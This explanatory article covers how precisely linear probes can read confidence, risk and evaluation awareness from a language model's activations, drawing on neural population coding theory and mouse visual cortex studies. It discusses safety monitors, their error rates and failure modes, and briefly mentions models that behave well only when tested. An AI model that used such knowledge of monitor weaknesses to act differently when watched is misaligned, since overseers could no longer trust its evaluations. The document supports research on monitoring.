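# How precisely a monitor can read confidence, risk and other graded quantities from a language model's activations

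## What it means to read a graded quantity from activations

Activation monitoring means inferring something about a language model's state from the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers for one token at one layer are the model's activations there. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 4,096 of them for each token at each layer, so we can treat its state there as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

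A probe is a small model that predicts some property from such a point. Most probes are linear. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) uses a few hundred prompts labelled "safe" or "unsafe", averages the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and fits a logistic regression with one weight per dimension. The score of a new prompt is w·x + b, where x is its activation vector, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant offset. This score is the point's signed distance from a flat boundary, multiplied by the length of w. Moving the point at right angles to w does not change the score. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to a position along one line, so its precision depends on the choice of line.

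The labels in that example are yes-or-no, but many properties that matter for safety come in degrees. Confidence, meaning how sure a model is of an answer, is the one researchers have studied most directly as a graded quantity, though their probes don't all predict the same thing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trains probes to predict the confidence that a model states in words, whereas *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a target closer to the model's actual reliability: the fraction of 50 sampled answers to a question that are correct.

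Estimated risk is another such quantity. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) converts the activations of Llama-3.3-70B into a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the stakes of a conversation. The third quantity is a model's belief that someone is testing or overseeing it, which matters because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass its tests for the wrong reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe for this belief from just 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair poses the same task twice, once framed as ordinary use and once as an evaluation, and the average difference between the two sets of activations gives the direction the probe uses. "Belief" here is shorthand for a state of the activations that goes with test-like input. Showing whether that state also drives behaviour requires separate evidence.

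In practice, a monitor's graded score is more useful than a bare verdict of "harmful" or "harmless". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score users' prompts to Gemini for cyberattack requests. A prompt that scores above a threshold τ triggers a safeguard. Raising τ reduces false alarms on legitimate security work, which uses much the same language, but lets more attacks through. The paper also tests a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model, which costs far more to run. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

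The cascade only helps if middling scores mark doubtful cases. If an error pushes an attack's score below the lower threshold, the second model never examines it. Human reviewers who work down a ranked list until their time runs out will likewise miss an attack if an error places it too far down. Anyone combining a probe's reading with another monitor's also needs to know the size of each one's error, since the noisier reading should get less weight.

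### Signal and noise

The mathematics for reading a graded quantity from activations comes from neuroscience. An animal's visual neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013) call this variation "noise" in *The sign rule and beyond*. In a language model, the equivalent noise is all the variation in the activations that remains when the quantity of interest stays fixed.

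Much of this noise is not random. It is nuisance variation, which comes from properties of the input other than the one being measured, such as topic, length or style. For example, XSTest, the prompt collection that Tsatsos uses for training, contains both "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The first question is as harmless as a request for a recipe, but it produces different activations from the recipe request because it contains an alarming verb. For a monitor that measures risk, that difference is noise. Such variation can be large. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign, Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% as unsafe. Because a network can return identical activations for an identical prompt, it is a separate question whether this variation follows the same mathematics as noise in neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025),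 in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, apply the theory to artificial networks, but they assume units with a little random noise.

For a quantity θ, f(θ) is the average activation vector over all inputs that share that value of θ. The signal direction f′ is the rate at which this average changes with θ. It has one entry per unit, which is zero for any unit whose average activation does not change with θ. The noise covariance Σ is a matrix that describes how activations vary across inputs with the same θ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of individual units, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of units varies together.

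### The smallest possible error

Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of the activations changes as θ changes. It is high when a small change in θ makes noticeably different activations likely. The Cramér–Rao bound is one over the Fisher information, and no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below it. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average at every value of θ.

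Computing the full Fisher information requires the whole probability distribution of the activations, which nobody has for thousands of units. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, work instead with the part that a linear reader can extract, and that needs only f′ and Σ. The derivation is short. Near some reference value θ₀, a linear reader estimates

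θ̂ = θ₀ + wᵀ(x − f(θ₀)).

When θ rises by a small amount, the average of x moves by that amount times f′, so the estimate keeps pace only if wᵀf′ = 1. That is the condition for being locally unbiased. The variance of the estimate is wᵀΣw. Minimising the variance subject to the condition gives the optimal weights

w = Σ⁻¹f′ / (f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′),

and putting these back into wᵀΣw leaves a variance of exactly 1/I, where

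I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

is the linear Fisher information. The argument nowhere assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. And because the weights are there to be calculated, anyone who knows f′ and Σ can reach this limit, which is not always true of the general Cramér–Rao bound.

For a single unit, the calculation is simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit's average activation rises by 0.2 whenever the model's confidence rises by ten percentage points. On a scale where confidence runs from 0 to 1, f′ is then 2. Suppose also that the activation has a standard deviation of 0.3 among inputs with the same confidence, so Σ is 0.09. The information is 2²/0.09, or about 44.4, and the smallest possible standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√44.4, or about 0.15. The optimal weight is one half, which means the estimate halves the activation's departure from its average. A typical fluctuation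 of 0.3 in the activation therefore becomes an error of 15 percentage points in confidence.

A second unit with the same response and independent noise doubles the information and reduces the error to about 11 points. A hundred such units would reduce it to 1.5. Real units share some of their noise, and the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ accounts for this by giving less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for irrelevant reasons. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) explains that information is greatest when the noise is smallest along the line on which the averages differ. Shared noise that lies exactly along f′, called differential correlations, looks the same as a real change in the quantity, so no choice of weights removes it.

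### Where the bound stops

Linear Fisher information measures only the information that a linear reader can extract. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of the primary visual cortex, where linear Fisher information about faces would be low even though the neurons carry information about them, because extracting it requires elaborate nonlinear processing.

It is also local, because both f′ and Σ can change with θ, so the optimal weights near a confidence of 0.2 may differ from those near 0.9. A deployed probe has to use one set of weights for the whole range. Hu and colleagues treat this global reader separately, as the optimal linear estimator, and choose its weights to minimise the average squared error over the values θ takes. If the averages f(θ) trace a curve through activation space, a single direction cannot follow them, and the probe will make errors that the local bound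 does not predict.

The Cramér–Rao bound also requires the reader to be unbiased, a condition that *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors* (Aras, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls "quite restrictive". Without this condition the bound fails trivially, since a reader that always outputs 0.5 has zero variance. *Information content in continuous attractor neural networks is preserved* (2023) gives a less trivial example. It simulates 100 neurons that encode a position and adds disorder in the form of random background connections. With weak disorder, a linear readout comes close to the Cramér–Rao limit. As the disorder grows, the readout becomes biased and the bound no longer applies to it. Eventually the readout is little better than a random guess.

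A biased reader can also make smaller errors on average, by pulling each estimate towards values of θ known to be common. The van Trees inequality, which Aras and colleagues discuss, limits how small the average squared error can be for any reader, biased or not. The error is at least 1/(J + P), where J is the average Fisher information and P measures how concentrated the prior distribution of θ is. For a normal prior, P is one over the variance.

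Suppose the single unit with its 15-point error is reading confidence that averages 0.5 across all inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The prior is then as informative as the unit. The best reader moves every estimate halfway back to 0.5, which lowers its typical error to 11 points, the same improvement as adding the second unit. But an input with a true confidence of 0.8 now gets an estimate of 0.65 on average, and the typical error on that input rises to about 17 points. This is a problem for a risk monitor, whose purpose is to find rare cases far from the average. The problem is usual, because a probe fitted by least squares to minimise average error shrinks its estimates automatically.

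### From published scores to errors

Studies of probes seldom report Fisher information. Instead, they report R² when the target is graded and AUC when it is binary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports both on the same activations, using R² for predictions of stated confidence and AUC for predictions of whether the answer is correct.

R² is the share of the variance in the quantity that a probe accounts for. Hu and colleagues show that the best global linear reader has a squared error equal to the variance of the quantity minus a term for what the units jointly predict. Divide that term by the variance and it becomes R², so

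residual standard deviation = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the quantity.

Even a respectable R² can leave large errors, because the typical error, as a fraction of the quantity's spread, is the square root of 1 − R². For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a peak R² of 0.58 for a calibrated measure of the model's confidence and 0.39 for the confidence it states. The typical errors are therefore 65% and 78% of the spread. Guessing the average every time, without using the activations, would give an error of 100%. Halving that error requires an R² of 0.75, and cutting it to a tenth requires 0.99.

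AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. To turn it into a distance, suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and let d′ be the gap between their averages in units of that width. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, has a standard deviation √2 times as large as a single score's. The AUC is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and turning this round gives

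d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC).

| AUC | d′ | False alarms if the threshold catches 90% of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.32 | 83% |
| 0.661 | 0.59 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 2% |

The top row is the Gemma probe for whether an answer is correct, which reached 0.59. The second row comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with that AUC would have to flag three quarters of the negative cases to catch nine tenths of the positive ones.

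The assumption is less reliable for the bottom rows of the table. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, checked the formula on 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age alone to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUC was 0.759 and the formula gave 0.760. In their simulations, the formula was very accurate up to an AUC of 0.8 or 0.9, but less accurate above that or when the scores were skewed.

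Their other finding, which matters more for monitors, is that the same predictor has a higher AUC in a more varied population. For two groups of inputs whose values of θ differ by δ, the best linear reader achieves d′ = δ√I. The single unit from before therefore ranks inputs 15 points apart in the right order 76% of the time, and inputs 30 points apart 92% of the time. A benchmark that compares flagrant attacks with cooking questions will likewise inflate a probe's AUC. R² also rises when the test cases cover a wider range.

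Neither number measures calibration, which is whether, for example, 70% of the cases a reader scores at 70% turn out positive. Precision is how closely the reader's estimates follow the true value from case to case. A reader that gives every case the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no precision. A reader can also rank every case correctly and still assign the wrong probabilities.

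*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measures the calibration of a model that forecasts events. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Probabilities read by a probe on its activations differed from the observed frequencies by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. This makes the probe's probabilities more believable, but it doesn't by itself show that the probe is better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

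## How shared noise limits what any reader can recover

Averaging is the simplest way to read a quantity from many noisy units. If n units respond to the quantity in the same way and their noise is independent, the average has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one unit, so averaging enough units can give any precision. Animals don't seem to benefit from this, since single neurons often detect small changes in a stimulus about as well as the whole animal, which has many neurons to pool. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, explained that the neurons share some of their noise, which makes pooling much less effective.

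Let ρ be the correlation between the noise of any two units. The variance of the sum then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding units shrinks the second term but not the first. At ρ = 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1σ², the variance of an average of ten independent units. Averaging a hundred copies of the confidence unit, which has a 15-point error, therefore reduces the error only to 5.0 points, compared with 1.5 if their noise were independent. Averaging 4,096 copies reduces it to 4.7. No other linear reader would do better, because equal weights are best for identical units.

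*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) shows that the benefit of adding units fades once there are about 1/ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation between units. The paper gives 0.1 as a typical correlation for neurons in the retina and cortex. At that value, the 101st unit adds less than a hundredth of what an independent unit would.

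### When correlation helps

Correlated noise can also make a quantity easier to read. Suppose two units each have a noise variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. If both units rise with the quantity, so that f′ = (1, 1), the best reader adds them. The sum has a signal of 2 and a noise variance of 3, so the linear Fisher information is 2²/3, or about 1.33. If one rises and the other falls, so that f′ = (1, −1), the best reader subtracts one from the other, which cancels much of the shared noise. The signal is still 2, but the noise variance is only 1, so the information is 4. With independent noise, the information would be 2 in both cases.

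Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the sign rule. As the quantity changes, two units have a positive signal correlation if their average responses move in the same direction, and a negative one if they move in opposite directions. When every pair's noise correlation has the opposite sign to its signal correlation, the units carry more information than they would with independent noise. When the signs match, they carry less, but the theorem guarantees this only for very weak noise correlations.

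As the correlation grows, information can fall and then rise again. For a pair of units with f′ = (2, 1), it is 5 with independent noise, 4 at ρ = 0.5, 5 again at ρ = 0.8 and 7.4 at ρ = 0.9. At such high correlations, the second unit closely tracks the noise in the first, so subtracting it removes more noise than signal.

Real neurons show the same reversal. In *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding*, Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2025) recorded output neurons of a rat's retina while showing it three kinds of film. For neighbouring pairs, they calculated how much the joint response reduced uncertainty about the stimulus. They then shuffled the repetitions, which removed the shared noise but kept each neuron's own noise fixed, and calculated it again. The shared noise was generally harmful with a flickering checkerboard but beneficial with moving disks,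 even though the noise and signal correlations for the disks were both positive and similar in size.

A unit can improve the readout of a quantity even if it doesn't respond to that quantity. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, show that adding such a unit raises the information if its noise is suitably correlated with that of the others. For example, two units with sensitivities f′ = (1, 0) and noise correlation ρ = 0.5 provide information of 1.33, whereas the first unit alone provides 1. Similarly, a probe for risk could in principle use a unit that responds only to a prompt's topic to subtract the effect of topic from units that respond to both topic and risk.

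The limit on averaging holds only if the units are identical. Suppose 1,000 units have a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. If every unit has a slope of 1, the information is 9.9. If half have a slope of 0.5 and half a slope of 1.5, the information is 288, and it grows in proportion to the number of units. The reader can subtract the weakly responding half from the strongly responding half, which cancels the shared noise and leaves some of the signal. The noise correlations are the same in both populations, so their average size alone is a poor guide to how much a reader can recover.

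Noise added later can undo the gains from cancelling shared noise. If later processing adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each unit of the (2, 1) pair, the information at ρ = 0.9 falls from 7.4 to 2.0. The uncorrelated pair falls only from 5 to 2.5, so it now carries more information. Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, found a similar contrast between two simulated populations of 100 neurons that initially held the same amount of information. In one, the strongest shared noise lay exactly along the signal direction. In the other, it was larger and tilted slightly away, so the information depended on the small angle between signal and noise. Independent noise in the next layer removed much more information from the second population.

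### Noise that looks like a change in the quantity

Noise exactly along the signal direction is what produces a ceiling on precision. Suppose that, on top of its other noise, the whole population fluctuates as though θ itself had changed by a random amount with variance ε. The noise covariance is then

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ,

where Σ₀ describes all the other noise. The second term is the differential correlations. A linear reader with weights w has a variance of

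wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀf′)².

But a locally unbiased reader must satisfy wᵀf′ = 1, so the second part equals ε whatever the weights. The best weights reduce the first part to 1/I₀, where I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′ is the information the units would carry without the differential correlations. The smallest possible variance is therefore 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is

I = I₀/(1 + εI₀).

However large I₀ becomes, I never exceeds 1/ε. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues reach the same result by inverting Σ directly in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018).

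Suppose θ is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, each unit adds 0.1 to I₀, and ε is 0.01. The ceiling is then 100, which corresponds to an error of 10 percentage points.

| Units | I₀ | I | Smallest error if ε were 0 | Smallest error with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 31.6 points | 33.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 3.2 points | 10.5 points |

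At 100 units the differential correlations hardly matter. But with them, going from 1,000 units to 10,000 cuts the error by only a quarter, instead of two thirds.

The averaging formula is the special case in which all units are identical, so noise that raises them all together lies exactly along f′. If each unit has slope g, then ε = ρσ²/g². For the confidence unit, with a variance of 0.09 and a slope of 2, a correlation of 0.1 gives ε = 0.00225, whose square root is the 4.7-point floor. If the units have different slopes, as in the population with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, f′ no longer lies along the shared noise, and the floor disappears.

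Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues concluded in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) that only differential correlations limit information in this way. Moosavi and colleagues point out that the original proof covered only certain kinds of covariance matrix, and they prove the claim for samples of increasing size from one fixed population. If the information rises towards a finite limit as the sample grows, the covariance must contain a differential part, with ε equal to one over that limit.

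They also break the information down by direction, which shows how demanding the condition is. The eigenvectors of Σ are directions in which the noise varies independently. If λᵢ is the noise variance along direction i, and φᵢ is the angle between that direction and f′, then

I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²φᵢ / λᵢ.

The squared length of f′ grows in proportion to the number of units. If a direction holds a fixed share of the signal, the information it carries therefore keeps growing unless its noise grows just as fast. Total information can reach a ceiling only if almost all of the signal lies in the noisiest directions, because even a small remainder spread over many quiet directions can keep the total growing.

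The ceiling applies to local precision, which is how well a reader can tell nearby values apart. Mahuas and colleagues simulated two neurons with differential correlations and found that the correlations always lowered the Fisher information, a measure of local precision. But strong correlations raised the mutual information, which measures how much the responses reduce uncertainty over the whole range of stimuli. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the average responses follow a curve, and Fisher information depends only on a small stretch of it.

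### Why the limiting noise is hard to see

Differential correlations add ε f′ᵢf′ⱼ to the covariance of units i and j. In the table's example, each unit contributes 0.1 to I₀, so the added correlation between two units has a magnitude of about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. That is enough to halve the information in 1,000 units. But the standard error of a correlation measured from T samples is about 1/√T, so an experimenter would need a million samples to make the standard error for one pair as small as the effect. Even with that many samples, ordinary correlations a hundred times as large, which may be harmless, would hide it.

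In a simulation by Zylberberg and colleagues, ε was around 0.001 and the correlations between neurons averaged close to zero, yet removing those correlations still raised the information. A low average correlation is therefore no evidence that a population is free of limiting noise. A high average doesn't show that such noise is present either, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that reducing correlations doesn't necessarily increase information.

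Researchers look for the limit by examining how information grows with the number of units, as Kafashan and colleagues did with recordings from mouse visual cortex.

### Noise that comes from the input

Differential correlations arise when a network receives a noisy input. Suppose the true value is θ but the input indicates θ + δ, where δ is a random error. Every unit then responds as if the true value were θ + δ. For small errors, this shifts the population's average response along f′, from f(θ) to about f(θ) + f′δ, so ε is the variance of δ.

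Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that cortex is limited in this way because its neurons receive both signal and noise from a smaller population, so adding cortical neurons would only add copies of the same error. The derivation of 1/ε covered only linear readers, but *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends the argument to nonlinear ones, since the brain cannot have more information than it receives. In a simulation of visual neurons, *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* likewise found that information-limiting correlations reduced the performance of both a linear decoder and the best possible nonlinear one.

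An experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues shows how much noise in the input can reduce a reader's accuracy. They recorded 52 units in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised monkey while showing it striped patterns at two orientations. From the information in the responses, they calculated that the best linear reader could distinguish patterns 7 degrees apart with 77% accuracy. Adding random noise to the pixels reduced this to 61%, and reduced accuracy for patterns 21 degrees apart from 92% to 70%. Fifty-two units are too few to determine whether the noise also set a limit on accuracy that recording more units couldn't overcome.

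Nuisance variation can have a similar effect. *Representational untangling* argues that it creates shared variation among the units that outweighs ordinary noise correlations. By the same mathematics, alarming vocabulary in a language model's input would put a ceiling on a risk monitor's precision only to the extent that it moves the activations along f′, the direction in which real risk moves them. A monitor with the right weights could subtract the rest of its effect.

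Whether noise is limiting also depends on what the reader is meant to measure. If a network's estimate of a risk is wrong and all its later units reflect that error, no reader can recover the true risk from those units alone. The error doesn't limit a reader meant to recover the network's own estimate, because it is part of that estimate.

### What a reader loses by ignoring correlations

These limits apply to a reader with the best possible weights, which depend on Σ. Many probes ignore it. The evaluation-awareness probe, for example, is a difference-of-means readout, whose weights are proportional to f′. Any linear reader recovers information equal to (wᵀf′)²/(wᵀΣw), and for this one that becomes

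(f′ᵀf′)²/(f′ᵀΣf′).

For the pair with f′ = (2, 1) and ρ = 0.8, the numerator is 5² = 25 and the denominator is 8.2, so the difference-of-means readout recovers 3.05. The optimal reader recovers 5.0. Its weights are proportional to (2, −1), so it subtracts the second unit even though that unit rises with the quantity. Ignoring the correlation makes the typical error 28% larger. At ρ = 0.9, the optimal reader rises to 7.4 and the difference-of-means readout falls to 2.9.

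In this example, correlation doesn't reduce the information available to the optimal reader, since the pair would also carry 5.0 with independent noise. The loss comes entirely from the choice of weights. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports a similar result in recordings from the brain area that receives signals from a rat's whiskers. Removing the noise correlations improved a reader that pooled the neurons by 44% on average for the largest pools, but made no systematic difference to the optimal linear reader.

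The loss can be much greater in large populations. For the 1,000 units with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, the difference-of-means readout recovers only 15.5 of the 288 available in information, and its typical error is more than four times the smallest possible. Most of the loss disappears if differential correlations dominate, because they add the same ε to the variance of every unbiased reader's estimate. With ε = 0.1 added to the same population, the difference-of-means readout's error is only 26% larger than the smallest possible. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that in the brain, too, many different sets of weights recover nearly all the information when it is limited.

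Correcting for correlations can also make a readout worse if the correlations change between training and use. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a formula for how much information weights fitted to one data set recover from another. If f′ stays at (2, 1) but the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0, the weights (2, −1) recover only 1.8 of the available 5.0, while the difference-of-means readout recovers all of it. The same problem can affect a monitor trained on a narrow benchmark and used on ordinary traffic, where topic and style may be correlated differently. Even if the correlations stay the same, a probe has to estimate Σ from examples, and errors in that estimate can reduce accuracy more than the correction improves it.

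### Estimating information from limited data

The same shortage of examples distorts estimates of how much information the units carry. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that putting measured values of f′ and Σ into f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ overestimates the information, for two reasons. First, a measured average contains random error, and squaring turns errors in either direction into apparent signal. Second, the measured covariance understates the noise in some directions by chance, and inverting it gives those directions too much weight.

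Training a reader on some of the data and testing it on the rest produces the opposite error, an underestimate of the information. The reader fits some accidental features of its training data, so it performs worse on the test data than the best reader would. In simulations with 50 neurons, this method needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true information.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the bias of the direct method has an exact formula, so researchers can correct for it. Suppose there are N units and T samples at each of two values of θ, which lie a distance δ apart. Let Δμ be the measured difference between the two averages and S the measured covariance. The corrected estimate is

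Î = (Δμᵀ S⁻¹ Δμ / δ²) × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(Tδ²).

The factor in the middle corrects for the inverted covariance, and the subtraction removes the contribution of random error in the averages. The correction can be large. With 50 units that carry no information and 100 samples at each value, the uncorrected method would give an average squared d′ of 1.35. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79, which would look like a respectable result for a probe.

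In the simulations with 50 neurons and 250 trials at each value, the corrected estimate was within 11% of the truth, and the trained reader's was within 24%. The trained reader needed 1,000 trials to match the corrected estimate. The correction also worked on the monkey recordings, although the activity of real neurons doesn't follow a bell curve exactly. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 50 to 150 trials, depending on the condition, but it was less reliable at first when the neurons fired so rarely that many trials contained no activity.

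If δ is too small, the two values of θ are so close together that random error swamps the difference between the averages. If δ is too large and the averages follow a curve, the difference no longer gives the local slope f′.

For a language model, the main obstacle is the number of dimensions. The corrected estimate requires more than (N + 5)/2 prompts at each of two values of the quantity, where N is the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it needs at least 2,051 prompts at each value. With fewer than about 4,096 at each value, a trained reader may still give a more accurate estimate. The few hundred prompts that Tsatsos used to train probes would be far too few. Reducing the number of dimensions first makes the calculation possible, but it can make the information appear to level off when it doesn't, as happened when Moosavi and colleagues applied a dimension-reduction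 method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit.

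## Mouse visual cortex: whether information levels off

Differential correlations would cap the information any reader can recover, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether a real population has enough of them to matter. Neuroscientists have looked for this cap in the primary visual cortex of mice, where they can record thousands of neurons at once. Four studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether the cap exists, though some analysed the same recordings.

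In each study, mice looked at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), and θ was the angle of the stripes or their direction of motion. Each showing of a grating is called a trial. The neurons contained a protein that glows when they fire. A laser microscope filmed the glow, and software estimated each neuron's activity from its brightness.

### A plateau at about a thousand neurons

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five mice. The gratings leaned 30 degrees left or right of vertical. After discarding trials in which a mouse was running, they had 217 to 332 trials of each grating.

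That is too few to estimate a covariance matrix for more than a thousand neurons. They therefore used partial least squares, which finds the directions in which the responses to the two gratings differ most, and kept only five directions. Adding more made the reader worse on new trials, because it fit chance patterns in the training data. They then calculated the squared d′ within those five dimensions, which takes the place of linear Fisher information when the two values of θ are far apart.

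They then compared random subsets containing different numbers of neurons. When they shuffled the trials so that neurons no longer shared noise, the squared d′ rose in proportion to the number of neurons. In the unshuffled data, it levelled off beyond about 1,000 neurons.

To measure the limit, they fitted the formula for differential correlations, assuming that information would grow linearly with the number of neurons if there were no such correlations. On average, the fitted curve reaches half its ceiling at about 530 neurons, 66% at 1,000 and 79% at 2,000. By this curve, information was still rising slowly at the largest populations they recorded, and reaching 95% of the ceiling would take about 10,000 neurons.

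Rumyantsev and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the noise fell in directions that didn't affect the reading. The largest shared fluctuation was about ten times the size of any other, but it lay almost at right angles to the signal direction. The limit on information came mainly from the third-largest fluctuation. A decoder that ignored correlations did almost as well as the best linear one, as the theory predicts when differential correlations dominate.

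The researchers also tested five more mice with gratings only 12 degrees apart, and estimated that d′ would level off at about 2.5. At that rate, two gratings would need to be 4.8 degrees apart for a d′ of 1. This is close to the thresholds from an earlier behavioural experiment, in which the best-trained of three mice could distinguish orientations 4.6 degrees apart and the other two had thresholds of 5.7 and 6.9 degrees. Rumyantsev and colleagues call the close match "probably fortuitous", since the experiments used different gratings and different animals, but they still think the limit in the cortex helps set the limit of perception.

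### Extrapolating from a few hundred neurons

Kafashan and colleagues recorded far fewer neurons, 273 to 386 in each of 16 sessions with four mice. The mice watched faint gratings drift in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Each direction had at least as many trials as there were neurons, so the researchers could apply the bias-corrected estimate of information to the whole recorded population without first reducing its dimensions.

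Shuffling the trials again restored linear growth and raised the total information. This shows that shared noise reduced the information, but it doesn't show a ceiling, because shuffling removes all shared noise, including the kinds that lower information without capping it. A few hundred neurons are also fewer than the 800 to 1,500 that Rumyantsev and colleagues think a recording needs to reveal the levelling-off. Kafashan and colleagues therefore looked for the start of a bend in the curve. With a ceiling of I∞, and a gain of c from each neuron if the limiting noise were absent, the formula for differential correlations becomes

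1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

Plotting 1/I against 1/N should then give a straight line. Its height at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinite population, is 1/I∞, or zero if there is no ceiling. The measurements fell almost exactly on straight lines that met the axis significantly above zero.

The estimates for 200 and 201 neurons use nearly the same data, so their errors are not independent, which complicates such fits. The researchers therefore fitted the gain from each added neuron, because those gains are statistically independent. This analysis favoured a ceiling over unlimited linear growth for almost all pairs of directions. It favoured linear growth on the shuffled data, so the method doesn't always find a ceiling.

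A ceiling estimated this way should also be higher when the image is clearer. In another set of sessions, the researchers compared gratings at 10% and 25% contrast. The recorded neurons clearly carried more information at the higher contrast in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling was also higher in three of them.

Kafashan and colleagues estimate from the fitted curves that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information. The number depends only weakly on how high the ceiling is. It is about 48,000 for a ceiling that would let a reader distinguish directions one degree apart 80% of the time, which is probably better than any mouse can do. The mouse's primary visual cortex has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, so most of them would be redundant for this purpose.

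Although the neurons are redundant, a small group chosen for one reading can miss much of the information needed for another. When the researchers chose neurons for one pair of directions, about 30% of the neurons held 90% of the recorded information about that pair, but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair.

### Precision that the animal does not show

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once and found much greater precision. Using linear regression on the activity, they could distinguish orientations 0.35 degrees apart in the primary visual cortex and 0.37 degrees apart in higher visual areas. On trials not used to fit the regression, they could distinguish 45 degrees from 46 degrees with 95% accuracy.

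If the errors follow a bell curve, that accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3 for one degree, or a d′ of 1 for 0.3 degrees. Under the ceiling that Rumyantsev and colleagues found, the same d′ would require a difference about 16 times as large. Some of this gap may arise because Rumyantsev and colleagues used gratings that covered a patch of the mouse's view 50 degrees wide, whereas some of the recordings by Stringer and colleagues used gratings that filled the whole field. Rumyantsev and colleagues expect larger pictures to raise d′, because neurons that respond to different parts of a scene share less of their input.

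The precision in the cortex was also far greater than in mouse behaviour. Stringer and colleagues compare their 0.35 degrees with a behavioural threshold of 29 degrees, which is 83 times as large. That ratio depends heavily on the experiment, since published thresholds for mice range from under 5 degrees to 40. But even the best-trained mouse, at 4.6 degrees, was 13 times less precise than the regression.

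The rest of the brain may read the visual cortex much less well than the best possible reader would. A regression learns its weights from many trials with known answers, but Rumyantsev and colleagues point out that a brain probably can't learn its own noise correlations, because a scene almost never repeats exactly. Kafashan and colleagues note that mice may also lack the motivation to do their best in a test. Stringer and colleagues raise the possibility that mice use the precise information for something else, such as the first step of another computation.

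Stringer and colleagues found more direct evidence that mice lose precision after the visual cortex. In a discrimination task, variation in the primary visual cortex didn't account for variation in the mice's behaviour. The activity that correlated with behaviour arose in a network of non-sensory areas. They conclude that the later stages that process the visual cortex's output, rather than noise in the cortex itself, limit what mice can distinguish.

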